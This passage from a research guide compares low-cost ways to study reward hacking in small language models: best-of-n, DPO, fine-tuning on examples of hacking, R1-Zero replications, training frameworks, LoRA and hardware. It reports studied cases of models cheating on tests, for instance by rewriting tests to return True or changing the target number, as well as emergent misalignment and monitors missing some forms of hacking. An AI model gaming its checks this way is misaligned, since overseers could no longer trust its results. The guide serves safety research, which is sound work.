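Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and supplied a rule for the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model played the humans, Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters served as proxies, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as

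√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Optimising much past log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The peak gold scores for the smallest proxy fitted √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, but plain log M reached 0.990, so the data hardly separate the two. Both fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or to its square root. In practical terms, ten times as many comparisons buys only a modest improvement.

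The same rule held for best-of-n and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning, which the paper computed by reweighting 8,192 stored answers per prompt according to the formula for the ideal policy. That calculation required no training, but like best-of-n, it is limited to answers the starting model has already given. The group did not train a policy and lists doing so as future work.

### Training on a fixed set of preferences

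Offline preference training does change the weights. DPO starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the policy to favour the preferred one. Its loss follows from the ideal policy above. If that policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward ÷ β), the reward can be read back, up to a constant for each prompt, as

reward = β × log(new probability ÷ starting probability)

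DPO puts this expression into the standard model of preferences, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two rewards. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) writes the result, for a preferred answer c and a rejected answer r, as

loss = −log σ( β·log[π(c)/π₀(c)] − β·log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

π is the probability under the policy in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer e⁵ times more likely and the rejected one e⁵ times less likely, the bracket becomes 1 and the loss falls to 0.31.

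The saving comes from generating the answers only once. At the pace of Wong's run, generating the 20,000 answers in a set of 10,000 pairs and training on them once would take roughly 5 GPU-hours, or $16. Using published preference data removes the generation step. The saving grows with the number of runs, because a researcher can train ten policies with different settings of β on the same pairs, while ten on-policy runs would each need to generate 51,200 rollouts.

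Training on a fixed dataset also limits which behaviors the experiment can reveal. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DPO as offline reinforcement learning without exploration. If no preference pair contains an answer that replaces the tests, the loss does not reward replacing them, even if that trick would have scored well. If the answers come from a model with a 0.09% baseline hacking rate, 20,000 of them would contain about 18 hacks, and DPO could learn from those the scorer preferred. The data would still lack a second trick that the policy would discover only after learning the first.

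The loss also does little to constrain answers outside the data. In the numerical example, the loss would still be 0.31 if the preferred answer became e⁵ times less likely and the rejected one e¹⁵ times less likely. The probability that both answers lose has to go to other text that doesn't affect the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with three possible answers and two contradictory preferences between the first two. The loss is at its minimum both when the policy splits its probability equally between those two and when it puts all of it on the third, which no rater ever saw. Strange behaviour after DPO may therefore come from the loss rather than from anything the preferences reward.

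The same group measured over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β, and used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. As in reinforcement learning against a reward model, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. When the KL constraint was loose, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion model was less prone to it and showed little or none under IPO.

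The training loss and the policy's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs were both weak indicators of the quality of its answers. A researcher who uses DPO should therefore save several checkpoints within the first pass and judge their answers separately, because the final checkpoint may reflect overtraining more than the preferences.

### DPO, PPO and refreshed data

DPO and PPO start from the same objective but can reach different policies. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible answers, in which a DPO solution puts 90% of its probability on an answer that the starting model never produces. PPO would not do this, because the KL penalty becomes infinite for such an answer.

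In practice the gap depends on the feedback available. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) reports that in earlier comparisons PPO led by roughly 10% with a gold reward model, but by only about 1%, averaged across benchmarks, when both methods trained on the same data. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) concludes from the literature that online methods do better overall, although DPO has won some comparisons, and notes that online methods need feedback on every new answer. These scores measure helpfulness and similar qualities, so a 1% gap doesn't show that the methods lead to the same misbehaviour.

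Refreshing the data periodically is a compromise between training on a fixed dataset and training on-policy. In iterative DPO, the researcher repeatedly generates new answers with the updated policy, has them scored, and trains on the new pairs. If the policy has begun to hack and the scorer gives the hack high scores, the next pairs will contain it, so training can strengthen it over several rounds. Iterative DPO still updates the data far less often than on-policy training. For preference-based reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each round, would raise the gold score by b·d·log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds would bring the same gain. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that the coefficients stay constant between rounds.

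Iterative methods may score better for a reason other than their fresh answers. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, ran controlled experiments and found that a key factor was the separate preference model these methods add to label new answers. Zhang then trained such a model and passed its judgments to an offline method. If the finding holds up, developers could get much of the quality without fresh answers. This approach would not help a safety researcher who wants to see what the policy discovers by itself, because the answers would still come from a fixed set.

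### Fine-tuning on examples of hacking

The most direct way to obtain a model that hacks is to train it on examples of hacking, often collected from a stronger model. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes each token of the examples more likely. It uses no reward and no sampling from the policy, so it needs an amount of compute similar to DPO.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) is a prominent source of such tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes them as single-turn tasks whose prompts state a grading method that the model can exploit. For example, one prompt asks for a thank-you note and says that the grader will count phrases such as "grateful", so a model can hack by filling the note with them. The loophole is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to discover it, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually does.

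Khursheed and colleagues used the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts as a test, which allows a comparison with hacking learned through reinforcement learning. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments where it could cheat, then measured it on new coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by hacking. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, but only slightly on the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts. The model already hacked often on those prompts, which left less room for an increase, but the result still suggests that the two kinds of hacking are partly separate.

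In the same study, the group also first trained some copies of the model to follow written rules, including one against ever gaming an evaluation. Those copies hacked less on the *School of Reward Hacks* prompts, both before and after the reinforcement learning, but they still learned to hack on the coding tasks. Someone who had run only the prompt test, which takes less compute, would have concluded that the rule protected the model.

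*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes more directly. Its task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one with the problem and one with the tests, and the model can rewrite either. The training data came from 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which the 15,599 that passed the tests were kept. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Smaller models fine-tuned on this data for five epochs still almost never cheated, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong, but later reinforcement learning brought out the cheating in many of them.

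The hacks also took different forms. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had seen the examples before reinforcement learning almost always rewrote the tests so that they returned True. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number to one it could reach and did not change the tests. The examples may have taught the larger model a particular method as well as a general tendency to cheat. But the evidence for this is only suggestive, because the models differ in size and no model in this comparison learned from examples alone. A monitor that has learned to spot rewritten tests could miss a changed target.

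Broader effects of the training may differ too. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour leads to misbehaviour elsewhere, can follow from either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by reinforcement learning with graders that rewarded incorrect answers, although a single score carries much less information than a written example. With reinforcement learning, the effect was stronger in models without safety training than in safety-trained ones, which differed from the paper's results with supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the starting model may matter more in on-policy training, which makes sense because supervised fine-tuning supplies the behaviour in its training examples.

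The result of fine-tuning also depends on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping early eliminated it and kept 93% of the task performance on average. Two fine-tuning experiments with the same examples could therefore give different results on whether hacking leads to wider misbehaviour because one ran longer.

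Fine-tuning on examples of hacking works well when a study needs a model that already hacks. A researcher can use it to make test cases for a monitor, or to study how a known hack changes the model's internal activations. It can't show whether a given reward would have produced the hack. It is also a risky way to test whether a safeguard will hold. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), synthetic documents seemed to give a model the intended belief but did not prevent misalignment after reinforcement learning.

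### Choosing the cheapest adequate method

The table assumes the researcher has already measured the baseline rate, which takes less than a GPU-hour for a model of about 4 billion parameters with short answers.

| Research question | Cheapest adequate method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the starting model already show a known hack? | Plain sampling, with 3,000 or more answers | It finds a behaviour with a 0.1% baseline rate about 95% of the time and needs no training. |
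| Which kinds of answer does a scorer overrate? | Best-of-n with increasing n | One pool of answers covers every n and every scorer, but only for behaviours the model already produces. |
| Which of several reward models resists optimisation best? | Best-of-n, then reinforcement learning on the closest candidates | Gao and colleagues found similar relations between proxy and gold scores, but different peaks. |
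| How does a particular preference dataset change a model? | DPO, with several checkpoints in the first pass | The dataset is the object of study, and Rafailov and colleagues found that quality can peak after a quarter of a pass. |
| Does an unwanted preference grow when the policy's new answers go back into the data? | Iterative DPO | Each round contains the updated policy's own answers, although the feedback arrives late. |
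| Can a monitor detect a specified kind of hack? | Fine-tuning on examples | The researcher needs a model that hacks, and its route there matters less. The results cover only the forms of hacking in the examples. |
| Will this reward teach this model to hack, and how soon? | On-policy training with several seeds | The answer depends on which attempts the policy makes and on how rewards change the next ones. |
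| Does a safeguard prevent hacking from being learned? | On-policy training with and without the safeguard | Khursheed and colleagues found that a safeguard could look effective on simple prompts and still fail on coding tasks. |
| Does training make the model's reasoning harder to monitor? | On-policy training with saved checkpoints | Best-of-n leaves the model's reasoning as it was, and fine-tuning copies the reasoning in the examples. |

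## Choosing a small model and task: the low-cost reasoning replications of 2025

A policy learns only if its own attempts sometimes earn a reward, so the starting model and the task largely determine whether a small run produces anything worth studying. In early 2025, several groups tried to replicate a DeepSeek result using a few processors instead of a cluster, and they found which combinations of model and task worked at that scale.

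### What DeepSeek claimed for R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used GRPO to train a base model, which has only learned to continue text, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. A program rewarded each rollout for a correct final answer and, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and took it as a sign that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning strategies that nobody taught the model.

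DeepSeek released its R1 models, but few outsiders could repeat the training because the base model has 685 billion parameters and the run took about 100,000 GPU-hours. A replication that fitted on one or two GPUs would let people without a cluster change the reward, try other seeds and watch the reasoning behaviour appear.

### TinyZero

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a code repository from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was an early replication attempt. It trains a policy on multiplication and on Countdown, a game in which the policy must combine three or four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. Given 4, 7 and 9 and a target of 59, it might try 4 × 9 + 7, get 43, and then find 7 × 9 − 4.

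The game suits a small model because a program can check answers instantly and lucky guesses are fairly common. If the policy must use each number once, there are at most 192 possible expressions with three numbers (six orders, sixteen pairs of operations and two ways to place the brackets), many of them equivalent. With four numbers, there are at most 7,680.

*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward's three levels: 0 for an answer the program cannot read, 0.1 for a readable but wrong answer, and 1 for a correct one. The pilot study's published code credits TinyZero for the task and the reward.

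Pan and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The 0.5-billion-parameter base model failed to learn to reason, while the 3-billion one learned to search through combinations and verify its own results. They also trained a version of the 3-billion model that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. They instruct users to run models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on one GPU and the 3-billion model on two. Their advice on memory mentions a critic, the second network that PPO uses, so the default run apparently used PPO rather than GRPO.

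The repository's description puts the cost of reproducing the "aha moment" at less than $30, without a breakdown. At the $3.43 per GPU-hour implied by Wong's project, $30 buys 8.7 GPU-hours, or a little over four hours on two GPUs. At $1 per GPU-hour, it would buy 15 hours on two. The figure covers repeating one run with settings someone else found to work. It excludes the failed 0.5-billion-parameter run, the runs with other model sizes and the instruction-tuned variant, and Alibaba's cost of producing Qwen2.5. Five seeds would cost about $150.

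Press coverage made the $30 result sound broader than it was. Tom's Hardware, for example, ran the headline *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, but the *TinyZero* repository reports a reproduction only in Countdown and multiplication. The original repository, under Jiayi Pan's GitHub account, is the one to use for a rerun, since modified copies also circulate. One copy gives instructions for a different experiment, which uses four H100 processors to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

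### Tina and its full list of costs

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2026) also started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled (fine-tuned on reasoning written by a more capable model). They trained it with LoRA on two Nvidia L40S GPUs, which they priced at about $1 per GPU-hour in April 2025. The best run used 7,000 mathematics problems, with eight problems per step, four answers to each and a cap of 3,584 tokens per answer. The resulting model averaged 50.6% on six mathematics and science benchmarks, against 41.2% for the starting model.

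Few groups publish their spending in as much detail, and the total depends heavily on what it includes.

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training up to the best checkpoint and testing that checkpoint | $9 |
| Training for one full pass through the problems | $14 |
| The full pass, with tests of every checkpoint | $31 |
| All five main models, with tests | $275 |
| Every experiment in the paper | $798 |

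The abstract leads with the $9 figure, but the group knew that step 450 was the best place to stop only because it had tested all 17 checkpoints. Those tests cost $17, more than the training. The paper lists the $14 run at 14 hours, which matches the price only if these are GPU-hours. Fourteen wall-clock hours on two GPUs would cost $28.

Wang and colleagues estimate that they cut the cost 260-fold, which matches the ratio between the $14 pass and the $3,629 spent on DeepScaleR, an earlier model trained from the same starting point. They list data figures of 28,000 for Tina and 644,800 for DeepScaleR, which seem to be counts of rollouts. If so, DeepScaleR used 23 times as many rollouts as Tina and each cost about 11 times as much, so the larger part of the saving came from using fewer rollouts.

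### Larger replications

Other groups started from bigger models. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported that long reasoning and self-reflection emerged in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues, who also ran the pilot study, trained the same model on the harder MATH problems in 27 hours on eight A100s, or 216 GPU-hours. Their model reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 problems.

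Wang and colleagues collected the table's costs and times for DeepScaleR and for Open-RS2, which used the same 7,000 problems as Tina's best run. They also tested all three models on the same six benchmarks.

| Run | Starting model | Task | Hardware or time | Stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown | 2 GPUs | under $30 | searches and checks its answers |
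| Tina, best run | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7,000 maths problems | 2 L40S | $9 to $31 | 50.6% on six benchmarks |
| Open-RS2 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7,000 maths problems | 24 hours | $42 | 41.6% on the same six |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 40,000 maths problems | 240 hours | $3,629 | 48.7% on the same six |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | harder MATH problems | 8 A100s, 27 hours | 216 GPU-hours | 43.3% on AIME 2024 |

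### Did the training create the reasoning?

Much of the behavior that the replications reported as emergent was present before reinforcement learning. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues sampled 40,000 answers to 500 MATH questions from base models and searched them for phrases such as "recheck" and "try again". Every model family except Llama 3 already used such phrases. Most of these reflections did not help. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the majority appeared in answers that ended up wrong, and in some answers from the 7-billion-parameter version, reflection turned a correct result into an incorrect one. In a later paper, Liu and colleagues found the same behavior in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

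The pilot study also reran Countdown with Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO. Until step 88, the policy mostly learned to finish within the token limit and put its answer in the right place, and its responses became shorter. After that, it got more answers right by retrying more, and its responses grew longer again. Liu and colleagues concluded that the training turned superficial reflection into effective reflection. The policy got better at the game by using a habit it already had.

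The GRPO formula helps explain the early phase. If three rollouts in a group of four are unreadable and the fourth is readable but wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the advantages are −0.58 for the unreadable rollouts and +1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth answer had been correct. While correct answers are rare, a reward of 0.1 for formatting can therefore affect the policy as strongly as a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

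Longer answers are weak evidence of better reasoning for a similar reason. GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token one. Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers. In their runs, answers kept getting longer under GRPO even when the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by length, and answers grew much less under it. Extra length can also do harm. While training Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, often saw what it calls an "oops moment", in which the model reaches a correct answer, continues reflecting and changes to a different one.

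The size of a reported gain also depends on the wording of the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics benchmarks when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question, and 7.9% when they used DeepSeek's wording for R1-Zero. Training raised the model to about 40% with either prompt, provided the training questions were varied enough. The gain was therefore about 7 points with the first prompt and 32 with the second, and most of the larger gain was accuracy that the model had lost because of the R1-Zero wording.

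Wang and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They hypothesise that LoRA works so cheaply because it teaches the model the format of rewarded reasoning without changing its knowledge. To test this, they removed the accuracy reward and kept only the format rewards. The policy still reached 50.6%, against 49.5% with the accuracy reward, but needed 850 steps instead of 500. They think the delay suggests that the format reward works best when accuracy guides it. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that very little of the gain on these benchmarks required rewarding correct answers.

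Chance accounts for part of the gain too. In Tina's best run, the checkpoint at step 450 scored 50.6%, while those at steps 400 and 500 scored 43.6% and 43.1%, and the 17 checkpoints averaged 46.0%. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score on that test by 3.3 points. Choosing the top checkpoint by its benchmark score is a form of best-of-n selection.

Wang and colleagues addressed this by running the AIME and another competition test ten times for the earlier models and for one of their own. They found that the scores moved by about 2% on average and that their conclusions held. LoRA did still match full training, since their model and DeepScaleR scored almost the same. But the gain over the starting model shrank from 7.2 points to 3.2 on the same six benchmarks, mainly because the starting model scored higher than it had in its single test. The repeated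 tests cost $110, more than training any one of the models.

A number puzzle like Countdown is far narrower than the tasks people care about, and skill at it is weak evidence of skill at programming. There is some evidence of transfer within mathematics, though. With one choice of prompt, Liu and colleagues got their best results on harder benchmarks by training on grade-school problems, which nearly doubled the starting accuracy. They attribute this to training that reinforces correct reasoning habits without adding knowledge. *VisualThinker* applied the same recipe to Qwen2-VL-2B, which takes images as input, and reported self-reflection and answers that grew longer during training. Accuracy on a visual benchmark rose to 59.5%, roughly 30% above the starting model but only about 2% above supervised fine-tuning.

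### Picking a model and a task for a safety experiment

These runs don't establish a single minimum model size. On Countdown, the minimum for Qwen2.5 lies between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues got steady improvement on MATH from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Yet Llama-3.2-3B, twice that size, barely improved until they trained it further on mathematical text. Researchers should therefore try two or three sizes from at least one family known to learn the kind of task they plan to use, starting with the smallest.

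The model should also solve the task some of the time before training begins. Liu and colleagues measured this with pass@8, the share of questions for which at least one of eight sampled answers is correct. By the formula for silent groups, with 16 rollouts per prompt, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time gives no signal in 85% of its groups, compared with 19% at a solve rate of 10%. In a study of reward hacking, the policy also needs to find the loophole some of the time before training, and if it solves the task honestly too often, it has little pressure to use the loophole. Khalifa and colleagues showed with Countdown-Code that Countdown can be used for these studies too.

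A model that learns quickly and rarely shows the behaviour under study before training can be hard to find, because the models that learn most readily can be the ones that already show it. Qwen2.5 models learned well but showed self-reflection from the start. Llama-3.1-8B showed none in the pilot study, so it would give a cleaner test of whether training creates the habit, but it might need more compute to learn. A distilled model like Tina's is a poor choice because its reasoning style comes partly from a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the new reward from those of the earlier training.

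The prompt format that gives the untrained model its best score is usually the right one to train with, since otherwise the early steps go into recovering lost ability. It also helps to log the format reward separately from the task reward and to train a control on the format reward alone, which cost $15 in Tina's case. Researchers should decide which checkpoint to report before the run, or choose it using prompts excluded from the final measurement.

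Most of this can happen before any training. Sampling eight answers to each of 500 prompts, from three candidate models with two prompt formats each, produces 24,000 answers. At the pace of Wong's run with Qwen3-4B, that would take 5.6 GPU-hours and cost about $19.

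## Choosing training software and hardware

Open-source reinforcement learning frameworks supply most of the software a researcher needs to run the training cycle. They usually combine an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, which generates rollouts quickly, with a separate trainer, which computes the loss and updates the weights. Frameworks differ mainly in how these two programs share processors and exchange weights, and faults in either process can spoil an experiment.

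### Training with slightly old weights

*Keep the Tokens Flowing* (March 2026), Hugging Face's survey of 16 training libraries, describes the standard GRPO trainer in the company's own library, TRL, as synchronous, with one function running each phase of a step in turn. Asynchronous frameworks differ in how old they let the rollouts become. The simplest designs generate the next batch while the trainer works on the current one, so the rollouts are one update old. ServiceNow's PipelineRL generates continuously and swaps in new weights between tokens, so different parts of a long answer can come from different policies.

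Running generation and training at the same time reduces idle time. Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL's streaming with the more usual asynchronous method, in which an older policy answers a whole batch of prompts and the trainer then makes several updates from it. Fitted curves predicted that, with unlimited compute, models trained by either method would solve about the same share of held-out problems, but streaming approached that level with less compute. These runs used 64 processors for generation and 16 for training, and the two are harder to balance with only four processors.

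*ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that an asynchronous system cut the time per step by a factor of 2.05 compared with a synchronous one, for Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on agent tasks. Part of the gain came from matching each kind of work to a suitable processor. If the same factor applied to Wong's run, it would save about $21 of the $41 cost with short answers and about $530 of the $1,030 cost with long reasoning. For short answers, the simpler synchronous design is usually worth the extra cost.

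Old rollouts can also change what the policy learns. Some frameworks discard rollouts that are too many updates old, which wastes the compute used to generate them and probably removes long answers most often, since these take the most time to finish. Other frameworks limit how far the trainer can get ahead, or reweight old rollouts. Reweighting multiplies a token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when generated. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5, and a cap stops rare tokens from dominating the update. According to Hugging Face, slime and Miles, two frameworks for large models, also ignore stale rollouts with a negative advantage. In an experiment where a monitor penalises cheating, that setting could remove part of the penalty.

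If rollouts can lag the policy by up to eight updates, a hack in the rollouts used at step 60 may come from the policy at step 52. A study of when cheating starts should therefore store the policy version with every rollout.

### What LoRA saves

LoRA adjusts a large matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, which has the same size as the large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% as many.

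The memory saved by LoRA often determines whether a model fits on one processor. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes of an Nvidia H100. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes. Hugging Face estimates that a rank-32 adapter, the set of added matrices, is about 50 megabytes, so its training state adds less than half a gigabyte. The key-value cache and intermediate values from the forward pass also need memory.

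Training an adapter also makes it faster to copy weights to the inference engine. Gao, Zhao and colleagues measured 5.5 to 6.9 seconds to send the 15 gigabytes of Qwen3-8B from one cluster to another, and 9.4 to 29.6 seconds for Qwen3-32B. The adapter is about 300 times smaller than Qwen3-8B. Within one cluster, sending only the adapter saves less time, because a full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 100 to 500 milliseconds, under 1% of a 54-second step.

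The evidence that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning comes largely from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. Its experiments found the same final performance and the same learning per example, provided that the data did not exceed the adapter's capacity and a few details were right. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* gives those details. The adapter should cover all the weight matrices, because adapting only the attention layers does worse even with the same number of trained parameters. The learning rate should be about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, even small ranks were enough. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when there was little data, with a similar tenfold difference in learning rate. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments in TRL, puts LoRA's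 compute at about 67% of full fine-tuning's.

Reinforcement learning may need little adapter capacity because its feedback carries little information. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, kalomaze argues that the main limit on LoRA is the density of the learning signal. A pass-or-fail grader gives at most one bit per rollout, so the 51,200 rollouts in Wong's run carried at most 51,200 bits of reward, while a 50-megabyte adapter has 25 million parameters. Fine-tuning on written examples provides information with every token, so it could use up a small adapter's capacity much sooner.

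However, a model trained with LoRA can differ from a fully fine-tuned one even when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which full fine-tuning does not, and that these directions cause forgetting. Shrinking them restored much of what the model had lost, with little effect on the trained task. Such side effects matter more to safety researchers than to developers, because safety researchers are often studying the side effects themselves. If a LoRA run produces reward hacking but no broader misbehaviour, the result might not hold for full training. A reasonable compromise is to explore settings with LoRA and repeat the main comparison with all the weights trainable.

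### Comparing the open frameworks

*From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) lists the stars and latest commits of the main frameworks as of mid-October 2026. Stars are users' bookmarks, so they measure attention rather than use.

| Framework | Stars | Latest commit | Points that affect the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 23,926 | 16 October | Trains large models of many kinds, with the most complete LoRA support in March 2026. Depends on Ray, a substantial system for coordinating processes. |
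| TRL | 19,551 | 16 October | Works closely with other Hugging Face software. The synchronous step is in one place and easy to follow. |
| OpenRLHF | 10,097 | 17 September | Suits prototypes of post-training methods. |
| slime | 8,686 | 17 October | Built for large runs with custom data generation. Had no LoRA support in March 2026. |
| SkyRL | 2,434 | 17 October | Has tools for multi-turn agents and can run scripts written for a hosted service. |
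| prime-rl | 2,175 | 19 October | Pairs with the verifiers library for environments and can train several LoRA adapters in one run. |

Miles began as a copy of slime, and its developers present it as production-level software in *Miles v0.1* (2026). Unlike slime, Miles supported LoRA in March 2026. It had 950 stars that month and 3,165 in October. Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning package, builds its reinforcement learning on TRL, so a change in TRL can also affect Unsloth users.

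Every framework in the table is a candidate for ordinary models of up to about 8 billion parameters, but fewer suit mixture-of-experts models. These models activate only some of their parts, called experts, for each token, and training them efficiently requires placing different experts on different processors. In March, Hugging Face counted verl, slime, Miles and prime-rl among the few libraries that did this properly. With the others, each processor had to gather every expert at every pass, which removed the advantage of activating only some of them.

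Multi-turn tasks also require software that manages the exchange between model and environment. *How to read an RL framework without believing its README* (2026) describes verifiers and prime-rl as covering everything from defining the environment to training. Since February 2026, SkyRL has worked with Harbor, a framework for agents that operate a terminal. Slime can require more work. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes using a modified slime for all its reinforcement learning, but writing a separate layer for multi-turn rollouts.

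Training frameworks usually offer common changes to the loss as settings. For example, Pan found that six of seven frameworks included Dr. GRPO. Researchers have to implement unusual changes themselves, because only 37 of 1,598 general training methods published between January 2025 and June 2026 had been added to any of the seven. TRL's maintainers add options to the main trainer only when they see demand, and slime's maintainers direct most methods to separate repositories. Safety researchers who add a monitor's penalty or change the advantage calculation will probably need to maintain their own copy of the framework, as the UK AI Security Institute did with TRL. Frameworks with a short, synchronous training step are easier to modify and check.

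Activations are easiest to read in the trainer, because it already runs each finished rollout through the model to compute the loss. It also helps if the trainer loads the model in Hugging Face's format, as verl, SkyRL and prime-rl can, because many analysis tools are written for it. slime and Miles instead convert the model for Megatron, Nvidia's software for large-scale training. Saving activations takes a lot of storage. One layer of Qwen3-4B produces about 5 kilobytes per token in 16-bit format, so saving that layer's activations throughout Wong's run could have taken 400 gigabytes. Computing a probe's score during training and saving only the score avoids this.

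A drawback of actively maintained libraries is that their defaults change. According to Pan, TRL now leaves out the KL penalty by default and in August 2025 began averaging the loss over tokens. A researcher who runs an old script on a newer version may therefore train with a different algorithm under the same name. Methods sections should give the library's exact commit and list the main settings, including defaults.

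### Choosing processors

Processing a prompt depends mostly on computing speed, while generating an answer depends mostly on memory speed. Gao, Zhao and colleagues compared two Nvidia H800s with six H20s, at roughly equal total cost. The H800 has almost seven times the computing speed of the H20, but the H20 has faster memory. On mathematics tasks with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the time the H800s took. On a game with many turns, where the model kept rereading a growing history, the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the time the H20s took.

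For single-turn reasoning, memory speed per dollar is a better guide than advertised computing speed. Hugging Face reports generating about 6,300 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, and 1,200 with a 32-billion-parameter model. At those speeds, 512 answers of 8,000 tokens each take about 11 minutes with the smaller model and 56 with the larger. These figures are for generation alone on a fully loaded GPU, so a training run will be slower.

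### Hosted training services

A hosted service runs the processors and charges by the token. Thinking Machines launched the best-documented one, Tinker, in October 2025. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, a user's script calls four basic operations, which compute the loss and its gradients, update the weights, sample answers and save the state. The user controls the algorithm and the service handles the GPUs (*Fine-Tuning Simplified*). Thinking Machines added Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, when it opened Tinker to general use in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Just loading a model of that size in 16-bit format would take 15 H200s.

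Prices change often. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training for Qwen3-8B at $0.40 per million tokens on 12 July 2026 and $0.44 on 17 July. Reading prompts and sampling answers cost extra. Thinking Machines' undated *Models & Pricing* lists sampling from the company's own models at $1.00 per million tokens for Inkling 2 Small and $4.05 for the larger Inkling. Prime Intellect's *Models & Pricing* describes a similar service that bills input, output and training tokens separately.

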